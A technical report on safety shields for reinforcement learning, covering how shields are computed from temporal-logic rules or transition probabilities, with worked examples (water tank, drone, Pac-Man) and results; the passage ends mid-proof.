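# Building safety shields for reinforcement learning from written specifications or from simulated actions: methods, guarantees and costs

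## What a shield is and the two ways of building one

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. On a road or in a factory, some of the errors can injure people or wreck equipment. One safeguard is a shield, a component between the learning program and its surroundings that lets through only the actions it classifies as safe, both during training and after deployment.

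### The learning loop and its accidents

The learning program is the agent, and everything it acts on is the environment. At each time step the agent receives an observation of the current state and picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, describe this environment as a Markov decision process, the standard model in the field. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $P(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward for each such step. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

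$$R=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a delivery drone that flies over a grid of cells. The cells are the states and the four compass directions are the actions. Wind makes the outcome uncertain, so a drone that heads north from cell 4A reaches 4B with probability $p$ and drifts into a building in 5B with probability $1-p$.

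The agent does not know these probabilities at first. It has to explore by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and some of those actions crash it into a building. A large penalty for every crash does not prevent these early crashes, because the agent receives the penalty only after it has hit something.

A penalty also does not ensure safety after training. The agent maximises average reward, so it may accept a small chance of a large loss if a shortcut saves enough time. In one of Könighofer and colleagues' demonstrations, the wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone in each cell, and the reward function penalised collisions. The agent trained without a shield still settled on the shortest and narrowest route, with a relatively high risk of hitting a building. A more refined method sets a separate limit on accidents, but Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) point out in *RECREG*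 that such a constraint holds only in expectation. Shielding instead blocks unsafe actions.

### Before the choice or after it

A shield can intervene before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of the safe actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the agent's chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues, who introduced both designs for reinforcement learning, called them preemptive and post-posed shielding.

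Pre-shields and post-shields are nearly interchangeable in theory. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) defines a post-shield as a function that takes the history so far and the agent's choice and returns the choice to execute. A "choice" is a probability distribution over actions, since many trained policies pick at random among several. The set of choices that a post-shield leaves unchanged is a pre-shield. Conversely, a pre-shield can be turned into a post-shield that allows every choice on the pre-shield's list and repairs the rest, for instance by removing the unsafe actions from the distribution and rescaling the remaining probabilities. If no actions remain, Heck and colleagues pick uniformly among the safe actions.

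In practice, the choice of design depends mostly on the learning algorithm. Some popular algorithms have "masked" versions that accept a list of forbidden actions as an extra input, which makes a pre-shield simple to attach. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a masked version of proximal policy optimization, a widely used training method. Where no masked version exists, a post-shield is easier because it only overwrites the agent's output. The agent needs no information about the shield, and the shield works even on a finished policy that no longer learns. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranking of actions. The post-shield then executes the highest-ranked safe action, and picks an action of its own only if all the ranked ones are unsafe. Because a post-shield replaces unsafe actions, a policy trained with one may still choose them, so the shield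 has to stay on after training.

To the agent, either design amounts to a different environment. Alshiekh and colleagues show that an agent with a pre-shield faces a new Markov decision process without the unsafe actions. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) defines a shield as a wrapper around the environment. The wrapped environment adds the history so far and the remaining safety budget to the state, and an ordinary learning algorithm can train in it.

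A shield that blocked every action would be safe but useless, so a shield also has to leave harmless actions alone, a requirement called minimum interference or permissiveness. This is difficult because an action that seems harmless now can make a later violation unavoidable. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which must brake long before the edge, when nothing abnormal has happened yet. A shield therefore has to judge an action by what can follow from it. Some shields require that no violation can follow, while others require that its probability stays below a threshold. If a state offers no safe action, no shield can help, and designers have to relax the requirement or supply a fallback such as braking or landing.

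### Which rules a shield can enforce

The rules come as a specification, a formal statement of permitted behaviour. The simplest kind of rule is an invariant, a condition that must hold in every state, such as "the drone never collides". Checking whether the condition holds requires only the current state.

Other rules require the shield to remember past events. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a valve on a hot-water tank that, once opened, has to stay open for at least three seconds to limit wear. Whether the valve may be closed depends on when it opened. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) illustrates both kinds of rule with traffic lights at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. A table of allowed and forbidden outputs is enough to enforce "never green on both roads", but to enforce "never switch green from one road to the other without an all-red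 phase in between", the shield has to keep track of which road last had the green light.

Both kinds are safety properties in the technical sense. A rule is a safety property if every violation has what Goodall and Belardinelli, following standard usage, call a bad prefix, which is a finite stretch of behaviour that no continuation can repair. Once the valve has closed after one second, nothing that happens later undoes the breach. If a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of internal states) can recognise all the bad prefixes, a designer can run it alongside the environment and treat each pair of environment state and automaton state as a single combined state. The rule with memory then becomes an invariant that forbids entering any combined state in which the automaton has recognised a bad prefix. Much of the shielding literature can therefore define safety in terms of "unsafe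 states" and still cover rules with memory.

Unlike a safety property, a liveness property such as "the drone eventually reaches its destination" has no bad prefix, because a drone that has circled for an hour may still arrive. Adding a deadline, say thirty minutes, turns it into a safety property. A shield cannot make an agent finish its task, but Könighofer and colleagues note that it can keep the task possible, for example by blocking actions that would drain the battery before the drone reaches its destination. Whether the drone then arrives depends on further assumptions about the agent, such as that it keeps trying random actions often enough.

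### Two ingredients, two families

Building a shield for an agent that acts on a physical environment requires facts about that environment as well as a specification. In the water tank example, the rules are that the tank must neither overflow its 100 litres nor run dry, and that the inflow valve must keep each setting for three seconds. The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues compute forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. That limit depends on the flow rates, which are not in the rules and which someone had to supply. An open valve can add 2 litres a second while nothing flows out, so the level can rise by 6 litres in the three seconds before the valve can close again.

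Bloem and colleagues build their traffic-light shield from the rules alone, with no model of the traffic or the controller. This works because the rules mention only an input signal and the lights, which the shield sets directly, so there is no need to predict what an output does. The rules alone are not enough when they concern something the agent influences only through physics, such as a water level or the distance to a wall.

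A simulator alone is not enough either. It can compute where the drone will be in ten steps, but someone still has to mark the cells with buildings as forbidden. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* automates much of the rest with one function call that turns a grid-world environment into a formal model, which the user doesn't have to write or inspect. The user still has to state the safety property, for instance that the agent should not reach lava.

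So every shield of the kind discussed so far combines a statement of what is unsafe with some account of what actions do. The constructions differ in who supplies that account and when the consequences are worked out.

A specification-based shield is computed before use. Typically, an engineer writes the rules and an abstraction, a small, conservative model that keeps only what matters for safety and allows everything the real environment can do. The tank's abstraction contains water levels and flow rates but not the heater's energy consumption, which the agent is meant to learn. An algorithm then solves a game between the agent and the environment on this model to determine which actions are safe in each state. During use, the shield only looks up the safe actions for the current state.

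A model-based shield checks each action at run time. When the agent proposes an action, the shield simulates what follows over a limited number of future steps, called the horizon, and rejects the action if the simulation shows a violation. Many agents are trained in a simulator, and *bounded prescience shielding*, which Giacobbe and colleagues proposed in 2021, runs that same simulator ahead of the agent. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) notes that the simulator must be available and fast enough whenever the agent acts, and that the shield does not catch an action whose harm lies beyond the horizon. Where no simulator exists, the shield can use a world model, a neural network trained on the agent's experience to predict what comes next. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* calls its version latent shielding because the simulation runs in the network's compressed internal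 representation of the environment.

The two questions are independent, so there are also mixed cases. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) argues that the complete and accurate model shielding requires is rarely available. Its method repeatedly learns a Markov decision process from data and computes a shield from it. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also learns a model before computing a shield, but its model allows for a range of transition probabilities instead of a single estimate.

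| | Shield computed before use | Actions simulated at run time |
|---|---|---|
| **Model given** | Alshiekh and colleagues; *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* | Bounded prescience shielding |
| **Model learned from data** | *Automata Learning meets Shielding*; *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* | Latent shielding |

The term "model-based" has several meanings in the shielding literature. Heck and colleagues call all shielding model-based, because every shield in their framework relies on a model. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the term for its own shield, which looks ahead in a learned world model. Goodall and Belardinelli distinguish three modes of their method: "exact" when the transition probabilities are known, "model-based" when the method estimates them from data, and "model-free" when it learns the risk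 of each action directly, without a model. In this report, a model-based shield is one that checks an action at run time by simulating its consequences, whether an engineer supplied the model or a network learned it.

### Where shielding came from

The idea of a component that only forbids is older than its use in machine learning. Ramadge and Wonham (1987), in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, studied systems such as manufacturing lines, in which separate events move the system from one state to another. A supervisor can disable some events ("start the machine") but not others ("the machine breaks down"). It should keep the system within its specification while disabling as few events as possible, and Ramadge and Wonham showed that a unique least restrictive solution exists. A pre-shield is nearly the same as a supervisor, and the events it can disable are the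 agent's actions.

The word "shield" comes from hardware verification. Bloem and colleagues wanted to enforce a few critical rules on circuit designs that were too complex to verify or came from suppliers who do not share the source code. Earlier enforcement methods halted a misbehaving program or held back its actions until they proved harmless. A circuit has to produce an output at every step, so the shield of Bloem and colleagues corrects the output immediately. In 2017, Alshiekh and colleagues adapted this construction, replacing the circuit with a learning agent and adding an abstraction of the environment. Fulton and Platzer independently developed a related method in 2018. Könighofer and colleagues describe it as justified speculative control, which handles continuous quantities such as speed and distance and uses a theorem prover for verification.

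## Computing a shield from temporal-logic rules

Alshiekh and colleagues turn the rules and an abstraction of the environment into two automata, combine these into a game between agent and environment, and solve the game backwards from the states that break a rule. The 100-litre hot-water tank is a small enough example to work through in full. Each second, the agent chooses whether the valve is open or closed, aiming to save heating energy. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and a closed valve lets in none. In either case, 0 to 1 litre a second flows out.

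### From formula to automaton

Linear temporal logic describes sequences of time steps. It extends ordinary logic with operators about time, and the tank needs two of them. $X\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds at the next step, and $G\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds now and at every later step. The tank's rules then read

$$
\begin{aligned}
& G(\text{level}>0)\;\wedge\;G(\text{level}<100)\\
\wedge\;& G\big((\text{open}\wedge X\,\text{close})\rightarrow (XX\,\text{close}\wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big)\\
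\wedge\;& G\big((\text{close}\wedge X\,\text{open})\rightarrow (XX\,\text{open}\wedge XXX\,\text{open})\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

The top line forbids running dry and overflowing. The middle line requires a valve that is open now and closed at the next step to stay closed for two more steps, so that it is closed for three seconds in total. The bottom line is the same rule for opening.

The construction accepts only safety properties. Alechina and Logan, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, give a simple test based on a formula's form. A formula qualifies if its only time operators are $X$ and $G$, which excludes "eventually" and "until", and if it negates only basic facts such as "open".

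A standard translation turns every such formula into a safety automaton $(Q, q_0, \Sigma, \delta, F)$. $Q$ is a finite set of states, $q_0$ is the starting state, $\Sigma$ is the set of possible inputs, $\delta$ is the function that gives the next state, and $F$ is the set of safe states. At each step, the automaton reads the agent's action and the observation from the environment. A run obeys the rules exactly when the automaton never leaves $F$.

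The tank's automaton has six safe states, which record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been that way for one second, two, or at least three. The automaton enters an error state if the valve switches too early or if the water level falls below 1 litre or rises above 99. Both limits are one litre tighter than those in the formula, which leaves a small margin.

The automaton can have far more than six states. Alechina and Logan note that, in the worst case, its size and the time needed to build it are doubly exponential in the length of the formula. A long list of interacting rules can therefore make the method impractical even before the environment is taken into account.

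### The abstraction

The second automaton, called the abstraction, describes what the environment can do. An observer function $f$ maps each state $s$ of the real environment to a label $f(s)$ from a finite set $L$. For the tank, the label is the water level in one-litre bands. The abstraction reads actions and labels, and must stay in its own safe set, $F_{\mathcal M}$, on every sequence that the real environment can produce. It therefore enters its error state only on sequences that cannot occur, unlike the rule automaton, whose error state marks behaviour that the rules forbid.

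An abstraction may allow sequences that never occur in reality, and it contains no probabilities, so an engineer can write one for an environment with infinitely many states or with unknown transition probabilities.

The tank's abstraction has 100 states, one for each 1-litre band from 0 to 100 litres. With the valve open, the level may stay in its band or rise by one or two bands, since the net inflow is between 0 litres (1 in, 1 out) and 2 litres (2 in, 0 out). With the valve closed, it may stay in its band or fall by one.

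### The product game

A state of the game is a pair $(q, m)$ of a rule state and an abstraction state. The agent picks an action $a$, the environment picks a label $l$, and both automata move:

$$\delta\big((q,m),a,l\big)=\big(\delta(q,(l,a)),\;\delta_{\mathcal M}(m,(l,a))\big).$$

Alshiekh and colleagues let the environment move first in their formal definition. Alechina and Logan let the agent move first, which fits the tank better because the level changes after the valve is set. Treating the environment as an opponent only means that the agent must be able to cope with every label the abstraction allows.

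The agent wins if the play stays forever in the set

$$F^g=(F\times Q_{\mathcal M})\;\cup\;\big(Q\times(Q_{\mathcal M}\setminus F_{\mathcal M})\big).$$

The left-hand part contains the states in which no rule has been broken. The right-hand part contains the states in which the agent wins automatically because the environment has done something the abstraction rules out. Alshiekh and colleagues include these states because the agent only needs to play correctly in environments that fit the abstraction. Without them, the environment could win by making the tank's level jump from 50 litres to 100, and no shield would exist.

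After an observation that contradicts the abstraction, the shield is in a state that counts as won whatever the agent does, so it allows every action. A tank could lose its protection this way if its real inflow exceeds the stated 2 litres a second. Alechina and Logan call counting such states as won a "debatable choice".

The tank has 100 levels and six valve states, which give 600 pairs. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all rule violations into one error state and all contradictions of the abstraction into one "paradise" state, so the game has 602 states.

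### Solving the game backwards

Some states break no rule yet but are already lost. The algorithm finds them by working backwards from the violations. Let $D_0$ be the states outside $F^g$. Each round adds the states where every action leaves the environment a reply that leads into the set found so far:

$$D_{i+1}=D_i\cup\{\,g \mid \text{for every } a \text{ there is an } l \text{ with } \delta(g,a,l)\in D_i\,\}.$$

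Könighofer and colleagues call these states *dangerous*. In their drone example, the first round adds cell 4A, because the wind can push the drone into the building at 5B whether the drone heads north or east. The next rounds add cells from which the wind takes two or three steps to do this.

Since the game has finitely many states, a round eventually adds no new ones, and the set has reached its fixpoint $D$. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) uses the usual name for $D$, the attractor of the bad states. The remaining states form the winning region $W=G\setminus D$, where $G$ is the set of all game states. Because the loop runs to the fixpoint, the result accounts for all future steps, and nobody has to choose how far to look ahead.

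Solving the game takes time linear in the size of its graph, $O(|V|+|E|)$ for $|V|$ states and $|E|$ transitions, a bound that *Automata-based Quantitative Verification* (2020) gives for safety games in general. To avoid rescanning the whole graph in every round, the program usually stores the number of safe actions left in each state. When it marks a state as dangerous, it follows the incoming transitions back and lowers those counts where needed, so it handles each transition only once. The main difficulty is the size of the graph, which is the size of the abstraction multiplied by that of the doubly exponential rule automaton.

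The shield's rule follows directly from $W$. In game state $g$, it allows

$$\text{Safe}(g)=\{\,a \mid \delta(g,a,l)\in W \text{ for every } l\in L\,\}.$$

A pre-shield outputs this list. A post-shield also needs a replacement $a'$ for rejected actions, and Alshiekh and colleagues let it be any safe action, "arbitrary but fixed". This ensures safety but can reduce performance, since two safe actions may lead to very different later rewards. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) criticize shields that sample a replacement at random or call a fixed fallback controller for this reason. Their shield simulates safe continuations in the environment model and uses the predictions to correct the agent's value estimates locally. In grid worlds, this improved performance without weakening the hard safety guarantee, even with short prediction horizons.

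### The tank, worked through

Band 1 is a level between 1 and 2 litres, band 2 is a level between 2 and 3 litres, and so on. At low levels, a state can be dangerous only if the valve has to stay closed. Two such states are those in band 1 where the valve closed one or two seconds ago. Opening the valve would break the three-second rule, and keeping it closed may take the level below 1 litre, so both states are dangerous after the first round.

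The second round marks band 2 with a valve that closed one second ago, because the valve must stay closed and the level may fall to band 1, which leads to one of the states just marked. Band 3 with the same valve timing is still safe. The level can fall to band 2 and then to band 1, but by then the three seconds are over and the agent may open the valve.

Now take a valve that has been open for a while, with the level in band 3. If the agent closes it, the level may drop to band 2 within that second, which is a dangerous state. So the shield blocks closing. From band 4 the worst case is 3, 2, 1, and then the valve can open. The threshold is the level at which three seconds of maximum outflow leave exactly the minimum:

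$$4-3\times 1=1.$$

Alshiekh and colleagues point out that closing the valve at 3 litres would often do no harm, because people might not draw any water. The shield blocks it anyway, since this is not guaranteed.

At the high end the level can rise by two bands a second while the valve has to stay open. The first round marks bands 97 and 98 for a valve that opened one or two seconds ago. The second adds bands 95 and 96 for a valve that opened one second ago. Opening the valve in band 93 could lead straight into band 95, so the shield blocks it. From band 92 the level reaches at most bands 94, 96 and 98, and the agent can then close the valve. Again the threshold is simple arithmetic:

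$$93+3\times 2=99.$$

A third round adds nothing. Only nine states with a permitted water level are dangerous, three at the bottom and six at the top, so the complete shield fits in a small table.

| Valve | Shield allows keeping the setting | Shield allows switching |
|---|---|---|
| Open for three seconds or more | Below 97 litres | From 4 litres up |
| Closed for three seconds or more | From 2 litres up | Below 93 litres |
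| Switched one or two seconds ago | Always | Never |

The thresholds for keeping the valve's position and for switching it differ because of the three-second rule. A valve that has been open long enough to satisfy the rule can stay open at 95 litres, since the agent can close it a second later. A closed valve cannot open at 95 litres because it would then have to stay open for three seconds. Between 4 and 93 litres, the agent can open or close the valve freely within the three-second rule, and it searches this range for the level that saves energy.

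### Why the shield is correct

The correctness claim is that the shield always offers at least one action and that no run of agent, shield and environment breaks the rules.

Suppose the game starts in $W$. (If it doesn't, the environment can force a violation from the start and no shield exists.) By the definition of $W$, every state in it has at least one action whose possible successors all lie in $W$. The shield allows only such actions, so the agent has at least one action to choose from and the next state is also in $W$. The same argument applies at each later step.

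Every state in $W$ belongs to $F^g$, so at each step either no rule has been broken or the environment has done something the abstraction does not allow. If the abstraction is valid, the second case cannot happen, so the rules hold at every step.

This argument depends on the abstraction, but not on the agent's policy, its reward or the probabilities in the environment. It therefore holds for a trained agent, an untrained agent in its first second, and even an agent trying to flood the tank.

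### Minimal interference

Alshiekh and colleagues prove separately that the shield blocks actions only when necessary. They suppose that the shield has blocked action $a$ after some history. They then construct a second environment, a Markov decision process $\mathcal M'$ that behaves exactly as the abstraction permits and picks among all permitted continuations with equal probability. Any finite sequence the abstraction allows therefore has a positive probability of occurring in $\mathcal M'$.

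The shield blocked $a$ because the environment could afterwards force a violation using only permitted moves. Any violation of a safety property occurs within finitely many steps, so in $\mathcal M'$ a violation has positive probability after $a$, whatever the agent does next. The history so far fits $\mathcal M'$ as well as it fits the real environment, so a shield built only from the abstraction cannot distinguish the two. If it had allowed $a$, it would have failed in $\mathcal M'$.

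So "minimal" means that the shield blocks no more than it must to work in every environment the abstraction covers, and some of the blocked actions may be safe in the actual environment. If the real inflow never exceeded 1.2 litres a second, the shield would still forbid opening the valve at 94 litres, even though the level would reach 97.6 litres at most. A coarser abstraction makes the shield block more of these safe actions. The proof also treats a one-in-a-million chance of overflow the same as a certainty, which is the main reason for shields with probability thresholds.

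Any safety specification that can be enforced has a unique most permissive controller, so there is only one least restrictive shield. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) uses this known result. The controller is unique because safe controllers can be merged. If two controllers each keep the system safe, a third can allow every action that either allows, and each step still ends in a state from which one of the two can keep the system safe.

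Plans that satisfy a liveness property can't all be merged into one controller this way. For example, a drone that must eventually leave its pad may wait any finite number of steps, but a controller that allowed every such wait would also allow the drone to wait forever. This is a major reason specification-based shields are limited to safety properties.

### Why learning still converges

Some learning algorithms are proven to find the best policy of any Markov decision process, given enough experience. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that such an algorithm also converges in a shielded environment, where the shield interferes with the agent's actions, because that environment is itself a Markov decision process. Each of its states is a pair of an environment state and a shield state.

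One of the argument's two conditions is that the agent observes the shield's state. For example, when a tank holds 50 litres, the shield overrides "close" if the valve opened a second ago but allows it if the valve opened a minute ago. An agent that sees only the water level sees the same action have different effects at the same level, so from its point of view the product is no longer a Markov decision process. This condition is unnecessary for plain invariants with a suitable abstraction, because the current observation already determines which actions are safe.

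The other condition is that the shield's behaviour stays constant. A post-shield may pick its replacement at random, but the probabilities must not change during training. Könighofer and colleagues repeated this condition in 2025 for both kinds of shield.

The agent converges only to the best policy in the shielded environment, which can earn less reward than the best policy without the shield when reward and safety conflict. Alechina and Logan mention that the tank might use less energy if the valve could close sooner than the three-second rule permits. The theorem also preserves only guarantees that the learning algorithm already had, and deep reinforcement learning, which stores its value estimates or policy in a neural network, generally has none.

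### The experiments of 2017 and 2018

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on a few small tasks, using one desktop computer. The 2017 preprint includes the Atari game Seaquest, which the 2018 conference version replaces with a maze modelled on Pac-Man.

| Task | Rules | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|
| 9×9 grid | No crashes; at most two consecutive steps on a bomb | 2 seconds |
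| 15×9 grid | No crashes into walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 seconds |
| Driving around a block | No crashes into walls | 2 seconds |
| Water tank | The rules above | Under 1 second |
| Pac-Man maze, 18×5 | No collision with the ghost | Under 7 seconds |
| Seaquest | Surface before the oxygen runs out; don't surface early without a diver | Not reported |

In the grids, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order. It learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of every action in every state. Only the agents without a shield collected negative rewards. On the 9×9 grid, raising the penalty for violations did not make up for a missing shield. The unshielded agent with large penalties never reached the top score, while the shielded agent and the ordinary unshielded agent both did.

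The experiment on the 15×9 grid compared ways of attaching a post-shield. When the shield replaces an action, the agent can either record a penalty for the action it proposed or credit that action with the reward the replacement earned. The agent can submit either one action or a ranking of three. Only the agent that ranked three actions and used no penalty found the best path, and the other variants settled on worse ones.

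The driving agent, a deep Q-network (a neural network that estimates the value of each action), steered a car around a block in an area of 480 by 480 pixels. Without a shield it improved but was still crashing when training ended, while the shielded agent learned faster and never crashed. In the tank, Q-learning and SARSA, a closely related algorithm, found an optimal policy with or without the shield, but needed much less time with it. In the Pac-Man maze of Alshiekh and colleagues, the shielded agent cleared the board from the first episode. In Seaquest, the shield prevented all violations of the two rules, but the agent's score curve looked the same as without it.

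The absence of violations is unsurprising, because the proof guarantees it wherever the abstraction is correct, and the two grid abstractions were exact. The experiments also showed that shielded agents often learned faster. Part of this speedup may come from extra updates. Whenever the shield rejected an action in the grids, the agent updated its estimates for at least two actions, and for up to four if it had submitted a ranking of three, whereas an unshielded agent updates one per step. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of these extra updates from the benefit of avoiding violations.

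A newer demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues avoids this problem. Their agent trains with proximal policy optimization and a pre-shield, which only restricts the actions the agent can choose from. The agent flies a delivery drone through a grid that contains a second drone, and the shield is computed from a game in which the second drone tries to cause a collision. Over five runs, the shielded agent never collided and converged in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward. The large speedup is unsurprising, though, because most of the difficulty in this task lies in dodging the other drone, which the shield handles for the agent.

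All the abstractions of 2017 and 2018 were much smaller than the environments they represented. The tank's game has 602 states. The car's position and heading are continuous, but its shield uses only eight sensors, each reporting whether a wall is within 60 pixels, which gives at most 256 combinations. In Seaquest, the agent receives raw screen images, while the shield uses only the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board. Alshiekh and colleagues read these values directly from the emulator instead of extracting them from images, which would not be possible on a real submarine.

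Shields can now be computed for environments well beyond this scale. Könighofer and colleagues report that state-of-the-art methods handle billions of states, but that real applications may need far more.

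## Computing a shield from transition probabilities

A shield computed from a safety game can block nearly every action because it treats unlikely events the same as certain ones. Heck and colleagues tested such a worst-case shield in a corridor of 15 slippery cells with a pit. It allowed only 2% of the actions of an agent that maximized only reward.

Sometimes no worst-case shield exists. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of sensors and actuators, which rarely fail but can cause a catastrophe when they do. A model without failures is too optimistic, but if the model assumes that they always fail, the agent can do nothing useful. A probabilistic shield instead tolerates a small risk, but someone has to supply the transition probabilities $P(s,a,s')$.

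### The smallest risk within a horizon

The central quantity is the minimal reachability probability $x_h(s)$. This is the probability of reaching an unsafe state from $s$ within $h$ steps if the agent acts as safely as it can. It equals 1 if $s$ is itself unsafe. For every other state, $x_0(s)=0$ and

$$x_h(s)=\min_a \sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,x_{h-1}(s').$$

This is a dynamic program. It computes the values for one remaining step from those for zero steps, the values for two steps from those for one, and so on. The work grows linearly with the number of states, actions and steps. The sum inside the minimum is the risk of a single action,

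$$r_h(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,x_{h-1}(s'),$$

and a shield needs this number for each action.

Suppose the drone is in cell 4A with one step left, and can head only north or east. Cells 5A and 5B contain buildings, and the drone has a 5% chance of being blown off course. Heading north ends in 5B with probability 0.05, while heading east ends in a building whether or not the drone is blown off course. So $x_1(4A)=0.05$, whereas the safety game only marks the cell as dangerous.

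The horizon $h$ matters because risk accumulates over time. A risk of 0.1% per step adds up to about 63% over a thousand steps and approaches certainty over an unlimited time. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a probabilistic shield with an infinite horizon can therefore be almost as strict as a worst-case shield. They suggest setting $h$ to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time that a safety procedure takes.

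### A fixed threshold

The simplest test allows action $a$ in state $s$ if $r_h(s,a)\le\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a fixed threshold. It uses only the current state and assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible after this action, which a reward-seeking agent may not do.

Könighofer and colleagues show the consequence with a chain of four decisions. At each one the agent can take action A, which is harmless, or action B, which leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The specification limits the total risk to 0.1 over the four steps, so an agent that always takes the same actions may use B at most once. At every decision, the risk of B is

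$$0.1\times 1+0.9\times 0=0.1,$$

because the agent could take A from then on. The shield therefore allows B all four times. An agent that uses it each time reaches a bad state with probability

$$1-0.9^4\approx 0.34,$$

more than three times the limit.

The shield could instead remember earlier risks and allow B only if the agent has not used it before. Könighofer and colleagues object that such rules tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and that they restrict the agent for past risks even when nothing went wrong. Forbidding B altogether would work in this chain, but in general this can leave an agent with no permitted action even though safe policies exist. They use the single-step test and accept that it does not enforce the limit on total risk.

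Their demonstration with the windy drone uses this test with a horizon of 20 steps and thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower thresholds led to fewer collisions in training. With a threshold of 0, the drone flew around the buildings and ended with a lower reward. With 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between them but kept slightly further from the walls than the unshielded agent did. These two agents learned faster and earned more reward than the unshielded agent and the agent with a threshold of 0.

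A little tolerance therefore helped on this map, where a small detour removed most of the danger. The thresholds limit the risk at each decision rather than the collision rate, so a drone that may take a 3% risk at one decision may take another at the next.

### The relative threshold of the delta-shield

A fixed threshold also has trouble in states where every action is risky. If a drone has drifted so close to a wall that even its best move carries a risk of 10%, a threshold of 5% blocks everything. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compared each action with the safest one available. Their $\delta$-shield allows action $a$ if

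$$\delta\cdot r_h(s,a)\;\le\;\min_{a'} r_h(s,a').$$

With $\delta=1$, the shield allows only the safest actions, and with $\delta=0$ it blocks nothing. With $\delta=0.5$, it allows actions with up to twice the smallest possible risk. The shield always allows at least one action, and designers can change $\delta$ during operation without recomputing probabilities. Jansen and colleagues lowered $\delta$ to loosen the shield whenever the agent stopped making progress.

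If some action carries no risk, the right-hand side is 0, and any positive $\delta$ blocks every action that carries any risk. In the four-step chain, a $\delta$-shield would never allow B. Heck and colleagues saw this in all their test environments, where a policy without risk existed and the $\delta$-shield blocked as much as a worst-case shield. They also tried an additive version, which allows an action if its risk exceeds the smallest risk by at most a fixed amount.

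Neither version limits the total risk. Jansen and colleagues acknowledged that a sequence of bad choices can still violate the specification with high probability. They considered a stricter calculation that assumes the worst possible later decisions, but it may leave the agent with no permitted action.

The researchers tested the shield on Pac-Man. To estimate the probabilities of the ghosts' moves, they observed the ghosts in small mazes and counted how often each one took each corridor, depending on roughly where Pac-Man was. They left the dots out of the model because dots affect the score but not safety. This shrank the model of one maze from about $10^{50}$ states to $10^{12}$. That was still too many to handle at once, so they looked only ten steps ahead and ran a separate calculation for each position. (Other shields compute the risks during operation instead.) They also treated each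 ghost separately and combined the results as if the dangers were independent. This can understate the risk, since the best escape from one ghost may lead straight to another.

| Maze | Ghosts | Average score without and with shield | Share of games won without and with shield | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7 | 1 | −360 and 535 | 4% and 84% | 10 minutes |
| 17×6 | 2 | −196 and 254 | 4% and 40% | 18 minutes |
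| 17×10 | 3 | −221 and −41 | 1% and 7% | 1 hour |
| 27×25 | 4 | −129 and 340 | 0% and 0% | 5.5 hours |

The figures cover 300 training games. In the largest maze, the shielded agent scored far better but never won. Jansen and colleagues explain that the shield looks only ten steps ahead, which is too few to keep several ghosts from surrounding Pac-Man. The learner was a simple Q-learning agent with three input features, such as the distance to the nearest dot. A stronger learner would have left less for the shield to improve.

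In a second test, a forklift had to deliver packages in a warehouse without hitting other forklifts. Jansen and colleagues shielded only the crossings nearest the exit, where traffic was densest. The share of successful runs rose from 16% with no shielded crossings to 31% with two and 71% with eight. Shielding more than eight had little further effect, so a designer can avoid much of the computation by shielding only the places where accidents happen.

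### Why no shield is both safe and fully permissive

The probabilistic shields described so far guarantee neither safety for every agent nor minimal interference, both of which the worst-case shield guarantees. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues remarked in the published version of *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020) that there is no notion of a maximally permissive policy for probabilistic guarantees. Heck and colleagues proved this in 2026.

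Heck and colleagues fix a limit $\nu$ and call a policy safe if its probability of ever reaching a bad state is at most $\nu$. A shield has *strong safety* if it turns every policy into a safe one, and *strong permissiveness* if it leaves every safe policy unchanged. For $\nu=0$, the worst-case shield has both properties. They prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, some environments have no shield with both properties.

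Their proof needs only a coin toss. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and the environment sends the agent left or right with equal probability. On either side the agent can choose a harmless action or a fatal one. Consider three policies:

- Policy L chooses the fatal action on the left and the harmless one on the right. Its risk is 0.5, so it is safe.
- Policy R does the reverse, and is also safe.
- Policy LR chooses the fatal action on both sides. Its risk is 1.

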